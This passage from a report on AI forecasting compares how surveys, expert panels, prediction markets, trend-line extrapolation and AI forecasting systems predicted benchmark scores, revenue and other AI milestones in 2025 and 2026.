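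Nobody can score forecasts about 2100 yet, but if the most accurate near-term forecasters mostly shared a view on whether to fear AI, that would be some evidence about the risk. FRI divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

One reason is that the opposing sides had made similar near-term forecasts. The tournament paper, as quoted by another reader, describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators" between the participants most and least concerned about AI. If two people predict the same score on MATH, the actual score can't show which of them is right about extinction. FRI's later adversarial collaboration had the same problem, because most capability questions turned out to be weak cruxes.

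Random noise would also hide a modest relationship. With 38 questions, many of them related, much of the difference between participants' scores is luck. Suppose that only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects real skill, and that skill has a true correlation of 0.2 with concern about AI. The expected correlation between scores and concern is then

0.2 × √0.25 = 0.1,

which is too small to distinguish from zero with 169 people. The result is therefore weak evidence that no relationship exists. It does rule out a strong one, and with it the hope that a short tournament could settle whose view of AI risk to adopt.

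FRI also asked tournament participants to predict one another's forecasts, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of every kind of catastrophe. FRI is testing whether this ability is an early sign of reliability on questions that won't resolve for decades. But someone can be good at guessing what a group believes while sharing all its mistakes, and this group's mistakes on AI benchmarks were mostly in one direction.

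More questions will resolve in 2030, eight years after the participants answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts 9%.

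## Forecasts made about one year ahead, 2025 and 2026

A survey that began at the end of 2024 collected forecasts of AI systems' benchmark scores one year ahead. Its forecasts for 2025 were close on several benchmarks, closer than most longer-range forecasts had been. By October 2026, several forecasts for that year had already proved too low, including some from people whose 2025 forecasts had been too high.

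### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest recruited most of its forecasters through its monthly newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, counts 421 forecasters. Of these, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of that group had five years or less. Half of the forecasters thought high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030, while the even-odds date in AI Impacts' survey of researchers that same winter was 2042. Three-quarters of the AI Digest forecasters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

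Five of the questions asked for the best score on a benchmark related to AI research. Two of these benchmarks have not come up earlier in this report. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. The last column of the table gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the result.

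| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The median was almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench. On OSWorld it was nearly 13 points too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, using a best score of 66.3% that it later corrected to 72.6%.

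The ratio of the actual gain to the gain the median forecaster expected, both measured from the scores after o3, was 1.04 for FrontierMath, 1.06 for RE-Bench, 1.35 for OSWorld, 1.74 for Cybench and 0.56 for SWE-bench Verified. So even in a good year for forecasters, progress on a single benchmark ranged from about half to nearly twice what they expected. A team that planned to write a harder hacking test once scores passed 75% would have decided to wait based on the median forecast of 62%, but scores passed 75% within the year.

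### Why the medians were right or wrong

The combined median forecast for FrontierMath, 40%, was less impressive than it looks because it combined errors in opposite directions. The median was around 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and around 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. A different mix of early and late answers would have changed the combined median.

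Better-informed people also made inaccurate forecasts. Epoch AI's analyst said in May 2025 that he expected the FrontierMath score to clearly exceed 50% by December, and that even 75% was a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems are labelled undergraduate level and half graduate level, so a system that could solve most graduate-level problems should have scored about 75%. He now thinks those labels are a poor guide to what AI can solve, partly because a system can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. He also thinks he read too much into o3. In one snapshot of the Manifold market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, traders gave a 12% probability to the range that turned out to be right.

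Respondents' forecast for SWE-bench Verified proved too high, but their reasons were sensible. They argued that reasoning models suit programming problems, that companies work hard to raise scores on this benchmark, and that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI agrees with these reasons and finds it slightly puzzling that the score stopped near 81%. When it pooled its own runs of many models, 87% of the problems were solved by at least one model.

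Only a few dozen people explained their Cybench forecasts. Some didn't extend the existing trend because they thought the tasks were hard. Many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. Their forecasts were therefore as much about what companies would publish as about AI, and they were wrong.

Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the share expected from calibrated forecasters. But the hundred or more intervals for each benchmark were all judged against the same score, so the average depends on only five outcomes, some of them related. Fewer than half of the respondents to each question gave a valid interval, and those who did may have been more careful than the others.

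People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the others did. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the small difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). As in FRI's tournament, the results gave little help in deciding whose longer-term views to trust.

### Revenue, risk levels and public concern

The survey's remaining questions covered AI topics other than benchmarks, and the forecasts on them were clearly worse. Four were about whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigns to its models in a given area, and the others were about revenue and public opinion.

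| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risk rises from low to medium | 60% | yes |
| Model autonomy risk rises from low to medium | 65% | yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises from medium to high | 30% | yes |
| Persuasion risk rises from medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
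| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts on the three resolved risk questions have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge skill. The error on the biological risk question is still instructive, because a foundation deciding whether to fund biosecurity work could have used that forecast directly. Under OpenAI's definition, a model was high risk if it could either help an expert invent a new kind of threat or give anyone with basic training meaningful help in making a known one. Many respondents thought models wouldn't meet the first condition, and Epoch AI thinks they were right, but they underestimated the chance that models would meet the second.

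The survey's largest forecasting error was on revenue. Some respondents may have confused annualized revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, with the total for the year. Epoch AI doubts that this confusion explains much of the error, because the survey supplied an annualized starting figure and most respondents probably multiplied that figure to get their forecasts.

The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, so better data might have removed about a fifth of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold. Only 57.7% of the 80% intervals for revenue contained the result, the lowest share for any question in the survey.

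However, respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. Some expected job losses and safety worries to push it up sharply, but it rose only from about 0.4% to 0.6%. The respondents thought about AI a great deal and may have assumed that the public would soon do the same.

### The scenario in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop over the following years, with many dated predictions. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates the pace of actual events relative to the scenario, where 1 means that events are keeping up and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast.

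The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual score was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of the one predicted. AI Digest's respondents also overestimated progress, but by less. The scenario was much more accurate on revenue. It predicted $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI earned about $20 billion.

The AI Futures Project puts the overall pace at roughly 65%, but that figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, where progress mostly matched the predictions, so the project averaged within each category before combining the categories. A plain average of all fifteen gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

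The grade for METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five, depends on which forecast is used. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from the project's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the project originally published, which contained an error.

The project graded itself again in August 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90%. AI progress may have sped up, but the project had also removed some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, where the scenario had been far too fast. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't measure how much progress sped up. The biggest error in the new grading was the scenario's overestimate of public attention to AI, which AI Digest's respondents had also overestimated.

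### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Digest's respondents volunteered, whereas FRI chose the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and will run until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the design. At launch the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists, 119 people who work on AI policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. They answer a new set of questions, called a wave, roughly every month. Unlike AI Impacts, which surveys a largely new group each time, FRI can see whether the same people change their minds.

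The launch report misreported one survey result. It said the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. Critics pointed out in November 2025 that the question had asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. Someone who is 90% sure that the slow scenario will win this vote, and expects 60% of the panel to choose it, should answer 60%, so the answer doesn't show how likely they think the scenario is to win. FRI corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will pick the rapid scenario. The mistake didn't affect the panel's benchmark forecasts, because those questions had ordinary wording.

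LEAP's fourth wave ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. In one question, participants forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, FRI reports that the median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast. FRI concluded that its experts were substantially underestimating progress.

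A reader objected that the test set had only 15 problems. Each problem is therefore worth almost 7 percentage points. When FRI asked the question, the four leading models had solved one problem each, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 scored 33% by solving five, two more than that total.

The objection makes the miss weaker evidence that the experts misjudged AI's programming ability, but their forecast of the published score was still badly wrong. A model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would still solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. Many models take the test and only the best score counts, so luck alone tends to push the record up. The experts should have allowed for this, since the question was about the record.

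In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year, a test that depended less on a handful of problems. The longest reported horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to its results, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. With nearly eight months of the forecast period left, this result was already above the public's median and slightly below the other two.

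Going from 1.5 to 3.5 hours by December would have meant doubling about every seven months, which was roughly the average pace since 2019 but much slower than the pace of recent models. The same experts gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Doubling every seven months from the Mythos result would reach eight hours in early 2027, so their median implied that progress would soon slow sharply.

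The panel now expects AI to have a somewhat larger impact than it did before. In the summer of 2025 and again in this wave, FRI asked panelists to rate AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants changed their rating by no more than one point.

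### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting and now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey for 2025 despite making large errors. When she reviewed her answers in January 2026, she found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had also underestimated revenue, predicting only $17 billion.

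She then published her forecasts for the end of 2026. She expected the record on METR's 50% time horizon to be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The record at the time was 4 hours and 49 minutes, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Within weeks, METR estimated that the next version, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

In early March, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already looked much too low. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The results on individual tasks impressed her more. METR had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. She now guessed that the horizon in December would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

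Her January forecast had leaned on the longer history. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised this to 24 because progress might recently have sped up. Two weeks later, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that rate, the record would grow in a year to

4.8 × 2^(365/89) = 83 hours.

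The recent trend therefore implied a horizon more than three times her median and about twice her 80th percentile. She had noticed the possible acceleration but given it little weight. The AI Futures Project's forecasters made a similar correction in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), cutting their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. METR's tests can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so there may never be a precise figure to compare with Cotra's forecast of 24 hours.

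She also forecast ten achievements that have no score. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing five of them by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of managing the other five, which were harder versions of the first. In August she graded them on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol models.

| Area | Easier task (about 80%) | Position on 13 August | Harder task (about 20%) | Position on 13 August |
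|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | not done |
| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | probably done | Make an excellent original game | clearly not done |
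| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | disputed |

The mathematics results were the most striking. Several systems got a perfect score at the Olympiad in July, a year after all of them had failed the hardest problem. AI agents had also settled more than a dozen open research questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof-checking software confirmed. Cotra first counted the journal-paper forecast as beaten, then accepted an objection that AI still couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper alone.

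AI was much less advanced at practical organisation. Cotra was confident that no AI had planned a whole wedding, since plenty of people would pay for one that could and she would have heard about it. She thought the birthday party ought to be easy by now but couldn't find an example. In one project that had built special software for Slay the Spire 2, AI agents won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of the 21 games they played two levels higher.

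Cotra judged overall that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her list of tasks supports this only weakly. If her probabilities were right and the achievements were spread evenly over the year, the expected number completed by mid-August would be about 2.5 of the easier tasks and 0.5 of the harder ones. She counted about three, plus one disputed. She also chose tasks that were easy to specify, which she notes tend to be easier for AI.

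She had given a 10% chance to near-complete automation of AI research by the end of the year and 0.5% to an irrecoverable loss of control over AI systems. In August she saw no reason to raise such probabilities just because easier milestones had come early.

Her median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion. She described the median as about a fivefold increase on $30.5 billion, but it is a 3.6-fold increase, and fivefold would be about $150 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times put OpenAI's annualized revenue above $40 billion in August, in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead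 of IPO* (2026). If both figures are right, these two companies alone had nearly reached her median four months early.

### Markets on the questions for 2026

AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026 and stopped taking answers on 25 January, according to the AI Futures Project. Manifold has play-money markets on the same questions, with much the same rules. Their odds show what a small group of interested people expected early in the year, but they aren't the survey's medians. The questions go beyond capabilities. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* is about whether Americans will see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, and most traders expected that they wouldn't.

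The best forecasts so far are for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number. In January, the record was 154, held by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and it had been growing by about 15.5 points a year. Cotra forecast 169 for the end of December, which continues that growth. In March, the median in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* was between 170 and 175. The AI Futures Project used 161 as the current value in its August update, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives 167 for OpenAI's September model. At 15 points a year, the record would reach about 172 by the end of December. Cotra's forecast would then be 3 points too low, and the record would have risen by 18 points over the year.

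Over the same months, forecasts did very badly on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of especially difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI added to the benchmark in the summer of 2025. The best score on 21 December 2025 was 18.8%, according to Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*. In February 2026, the median forecast on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31, 2026?* was a score of 60–70%, and traders gave only a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more.

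By the middle of June, traders on Manifold put the probability of a score of at least 80% at 98.9%. In September, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. Epoch AI had corrected the problems in June, so the February traders weren't forecasting exactly the same test. Their market's rules, however, allow for a revised set of comparable difficulty.

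One result from a play-money market with 24 traders is weak evidence of anyone's calibration. But other people had also expected FrontierMath to remain unsaturated for years. In 2025, only 23% of LEAP's experts and 6% of its public panel predicted that AI would saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030. Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026.

The market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* limits the effect of one lucky or unlucky test by using the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon for every record-setting model over twelve months. In March, the median forecast was a doubling time of 3.5 to 4 months. One trader calculated that the answer would be 3.7 months if METR published nothing after Opus 4.6, so the outcome depended partly on how many more models METR would manage to measure.

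### What separates good years from bad ones

The 2026 forecasts may look better in January than they do in October. A record score can only rise, so a forecast of one can prove too low at any point in the year but can't prove too high until the year ends. The LiveCodeBench Pro and Tier 4 forecasts were certainly too low. Any 2026 forecasts that turn out too high, as the 2025 forecast for SWE-bench Verified did, can't be identified yet because their questions are still open.

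The timing of big advances seems to explain much of the difference in accuracy between years. The largest jump that affected the 2025 survey was o3, and about two-thirds of the ranked forecasters answered after its announcement. In 2022, Minerva and ChatGPT both appeared after forecasters had made their predictions. Opus 4.6 and Mythos also came after Cotra's January forecasts. The best evidence comes from the 2025 survey, where answers to the same question were too low before o3 and slightly too high after it. If so, forecasts are accurate mainly in years when the biggest surprise comes before they are made, and forecasters can't know in January whether it already has.

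A forecast's usefulness also depends on which measure it predicts. The Epoch Capabilities Index rose at about its usual rate in 2026, while Tier 4 scores went from under 20% to nearly 100%. The index averages dozens of benchmarks, which smooths out uneven progress across areas. Progress on Cotra's milestones was also uneven, with mathematics far ahead of her expectations and logistics roughly on schedule. Someone could have relied on the index forecast to plan a general budget for AI safety research, but not to plan the next mathematics test.

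The people who took part in 2025 expected fast progress and did well, while LEAP's more conventional experts did worse. The two groups answered different questions about different periods, so the gap may not be due to who took part. Cotra and the AI Futures Project also expected fast progress. They overestimated SWE-bench Verified in 2025, then found early in 2026 that software abilities were growing faster than they had thought. If Cotra had responded to her 2025 errors by lowering all her capability forecasts for 2026, her time-horizon forecast would have been even less accurate.

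## Human judgement compared with trend lines and AI forecasters

A decision-maker can extend a trend line in a spreadsheet, or have an AI system research a question and estimate a probability, at almost no cost. A crowd's forecast is worth paying for only if it improves on these methods. Few studies compare the three on AI benchmarks. In 2025, a statistical forecast did slightly better than a human crowd on two of three benchmarks and much worse on the third. AI systems have come close to the best human forecasters in contests on general questions, but those contests barely test the ability to forecast AI progress.

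### Extending a trend

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 10% to 30% in the past year. A straight-line projection gives 50% a year from now and an impossible 110% in four years. Scores also tend to rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Forecasters therefore often fit an S-curve.

To do this, write the score as a fraction p and convert it to log-odds:

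log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 10% becomes ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20, and a score of 30% becomes ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. The log-odds rose by 1.35 in a year. Another year at the same rate takes them to 0.50, which converts back to a score of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.50)) = 0.62.

The S-curve therefore gives 62%, compared with 50% for the straight line. With more than two past scores, the forecaster converts them all and fits a line to the converted scores.

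The last column of the table shows what happens if the answer key is wrong for a tenth of the questions, so a perfect system would score 90%. The forecaster then uses ln(p / (0.9 − p)) instead.

| Time | Straight line | S-curve up to 100% | S-curve up to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Now | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| In 1 year | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| In 2 years | 70% | 86% | 80% |
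| In 3 years | 90% | 96% | 87% |
| In 4 years | 110% | 99% | 89% |

The faulty questions hardly affect the forecast for next year, but they change the forecast for three years from now by 9 points. The ordinary S-curve would also give a date for the score passing 90%, although the score will never get that high.

With only two data points, the forecast also depends heavily on each score. If the first score had been 5% instead of 10%, the S-curve would give 78% for next year. If it had been 15%, the curve would give 51%. On a benchmark with 40 problems, two lucky or unlucky answers would shift the first score that much. With only one past score, there is no trend to extend.

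A curve fitted to past scores can't account for methods not yet invented. For example, extrapolating from the FrontierMath scores available in early December 2024 would not have predicted o3's jump later that month.

Changes to the test can distort the trend as well. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven systems that METR had measured with both the old and new versions of its time-horizon test. He estimated that a doubling on the old version corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. A forecaster who joined old results to new ones without adjusting them would see faster growth than either version shows alone. The sample is small, and the 95% interval runs from just over a doubling to a 2.6-fold increase.

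### Forecasting from release dates and computing power

Statisticians can also forecast benchmark scores from the computing power used to train a model. This works well within one family of models, but a newer family may get more out of the same computing power. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) accounts for this by extracting a few general measures of capability from models' scores on many benchmarks and letting families differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into capability. A single factor explained about 80% of the variation in scores, as would be expected if models that do well on one test usually do well on others.

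An S-curve seems to be a reasonable shape for benchmark forecasts. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fitted one to the best GPQA scores at each level of training compute, using commercial models whose training compute was known. A much more flexible curve gave largely similar results. However, companies no longer publish the training compute of most leading models, so forecasters usually have to use release dates instead.

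*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to predict benchmark scores. Two predicted the score directly from release date or training compute. The other four first predicted a general measure of capability, then used it to predict the score. This measure was either the shared factor behind many benchmark scores or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

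The researchers tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks by fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The table shows the root mean squared error for the best models, in percentage points. This measure gives extra weight to large misses.

| Method | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
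| Through the shared factor | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Release dates worked well because they reflect both better methods and more computing power. But some of the test periods were only two months long, so these errors are weak evidence of accuracy a year ahead.

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) reports much smaller errors, of 0.6 to 4.1 points depending on the type of task, but over a far shorter period. It used AI agents' scores from the first eight hours of work on a task to predict their scores after 10 or 12 hours. Such predictions could help someone decide when to stop a test, but they don't show how well next year's models will perform.

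### A trend line against the crowd in 2025

Pimpale and colleagues also made forecasts in February 2025, using release dates and Elo ratings to predict the best January 2026 scores on three benchmarks that AI Digest's survey covered. The survey's forecasts date from around the same time.

| Benchmark | Survey median | Statistical forecast | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
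| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

The statistical forecast was slightly closer on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but both methods erred in the same direction, so averaging them would have helped very little. Epoch AI thinks the survey's Cybench forecasts were too low partly because people didn't extend the existing trend, but extending it with the statistical method would still have given a forecast 16 points too low.

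The crowd did far better than the statistical forecast on RE-Bench. The researchers behind the statistical forecast expected a score of 1, the level of a human expert, around December 2026. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13 a year earlier, though on only five of the seven tasks. The researchers had warned that their forecast might be too low because it relied on scores from METR, which had made little effort to get the best performance out of the models.

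A trend-line forecast can depend more on which scores are used than on which curve is fitted to them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' own simple harness, and 62.2% with the best public harness. Their forecast for January 2026 was 54% when they used only scores from the simple harness, and 87% when they included the best public results.

Three benchmarks are too few to show which method is better in general. In FRI's larger 2022 tournament, participants typically failed to beat simple extrapolation, but most of the questions weren't about AI. Together, the two results suggest that forecasters should have a specific reason for departing from a sensible trend line, as the crowd seems to have had on RE-Bench.

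### Why an index is easier to forecast

Pimpale and colleagues cite earlier work by David Owen, who could predict average performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, from training compute but couldn't predict performance on individual tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index takes advantage of the same pattern. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

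score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models don't have to take the same test to be compared, as long as other models link their tests together.

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year on this scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The table shows how that steady rise would change scores on three invented benchmarks, starting from a model with a capability of 2.

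| Benchmark | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium difficulty, gradual rise (D = 2.5, α = 2) | 27% | 52% | 77% |
| Medium difficulty, steep rise (D = 2.5, α = 5) | 8% | 56% | 95% |
| Hard, gradual rise (D = 4, α = 2) | 2% | 5% | 14% |

Someone who looked only at the second benchmark would think AI had made a sudden leap, while someone who looked only at the third would see little progress. Forecasts of the second are also more sensitive to errors in predicting capability. If capability next year were 0.1 units higher than expected, the score would be 12 points higher than forecast on the second benchmark but only 1 point higher on the third.

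Averaging also removes some of the noise in individual tests. If forecasts for 25 benchmarks each have a typical error of 10 points, and the errors are independent, the forecast of their average score has a typical error of 2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the typical error is 3.7 points. When one benchmark saturates, Epoch AI can add harder ones to the index.

Ho and colleagues tested the index by extending its trend from September 2024, just before the first reasoning models appeared. They chose this date to make the test as hard as possible, but the trend still underestimated the following year's progress only slightly. On FrontierMath, the arrival of reasoning models raised the record score twelvefold.

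The index is less predictable over longer periods. The researchers looked for a change in its growth rate and found one in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecast that extended the earlier trend for 18 months would have been too low by about half a unit, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In simulations, their method can detect a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations where the rate hadn't changed.

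Converting a good forecast of the index into another measure also makes it less precise. Ho and colleagues' trend implies that AI systems will have a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, but the 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They also found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than the index predicted, and worse on a test of recognising places in images.

A funder that wants a one-year forecast of the index itself may not need a crowd of forecasters. Cotra's forecast for 2026, one of the best so far, simply continued the recent trend.

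### How AI systems compare with people

AI forecasters usually combine a language model with news searches. The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, is more elaborate. Several copies of a model research a question separately, and another runs further searches to resolve their disagreements. A statistical correction then moves the answer away from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities that are too close to 50%, such as 60% when 85% would be right.

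ForecastBench, which FRI runs, tests systems like this on events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. As Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe it, the benchmark gives AI systems 1,000 questions every two weeks. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program writes others from regularly updated data, such as share prices or the number of protests in a country. The questions written by the program cover dates from one week to ten years away.

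In the first comparison with people, in 2024, superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the best AI system, which was about as accurate as the public's median forecast.

The gap between AI forecasters and superforecasters has since closed or nearly closed. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bridgewater's system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on past ForecastBench questions. The system did slightly worse than market prices on 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market, but its forecasts combined with the prices were more accurate than the prices alone. A forecaster can therefore be worth consulting even if it is less accurate than the method already in use, provided it makes different mistakes.

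In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI models had probably matched superforecasters on the benchmark.

Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI systems, called bots, with its top human forecasters, called Pros. The tournament from January to April 2026 had 297 scored questions and 173 bots, 62 from Metaculus and 111 from outside developers. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus combined the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the best bots. The bot team scored −1.25 against the Pros, where 0 would mean equal accuracy. The 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team may have been more accurate. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03.

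Nine of the ten individual Pros beat every individual bot, although luck affects differences between individuals more. The bot team did best on the 21 questions with numerical answers, where it scored 3.47 against the Pros. Benchmark forecasts are usually numerical, so this result would be encouraging if the sample were larger.

Teams of two to ten top bots were about equally accurate, but adding weaker bots made the forecast worse, and a team of all 173 was clearly less accurate.

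### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes FRI's claim in *Not So Fast*. It objects that FRI compares improving AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Today's systems answer different questions from those in the exercise, so FRI has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and errors in that adjustment could be as large as the small gap FRI is trying to measure.

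Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many of the benchmark's questions are about weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to data helps more than judgement. FRI also tests many systems, which gives AI more chances to beat the human score by luck. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, most questions resolved by March 2026 were short-term. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its objections are about the test's design, and anyone can check them.

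Another weakness of the questions taken from prediction markets is that forecasters see the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous critique, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price. None reliably did better after a correction for the number of forecasters tested, though one AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so. Two forecasters could therefore score equally on these questions by staying near the market price, and their scores would reveal little about their own judgement.

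The Metaculus result avoids the problem of an old human baseline, since people and bots answered the same questions in the same months. Metaculus also hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, and the teams performed almost equally. The claim that the best AI systems are now close to top human forecasters on short-term questions therefore looks sound, even if FRI's word "parity" is premature.

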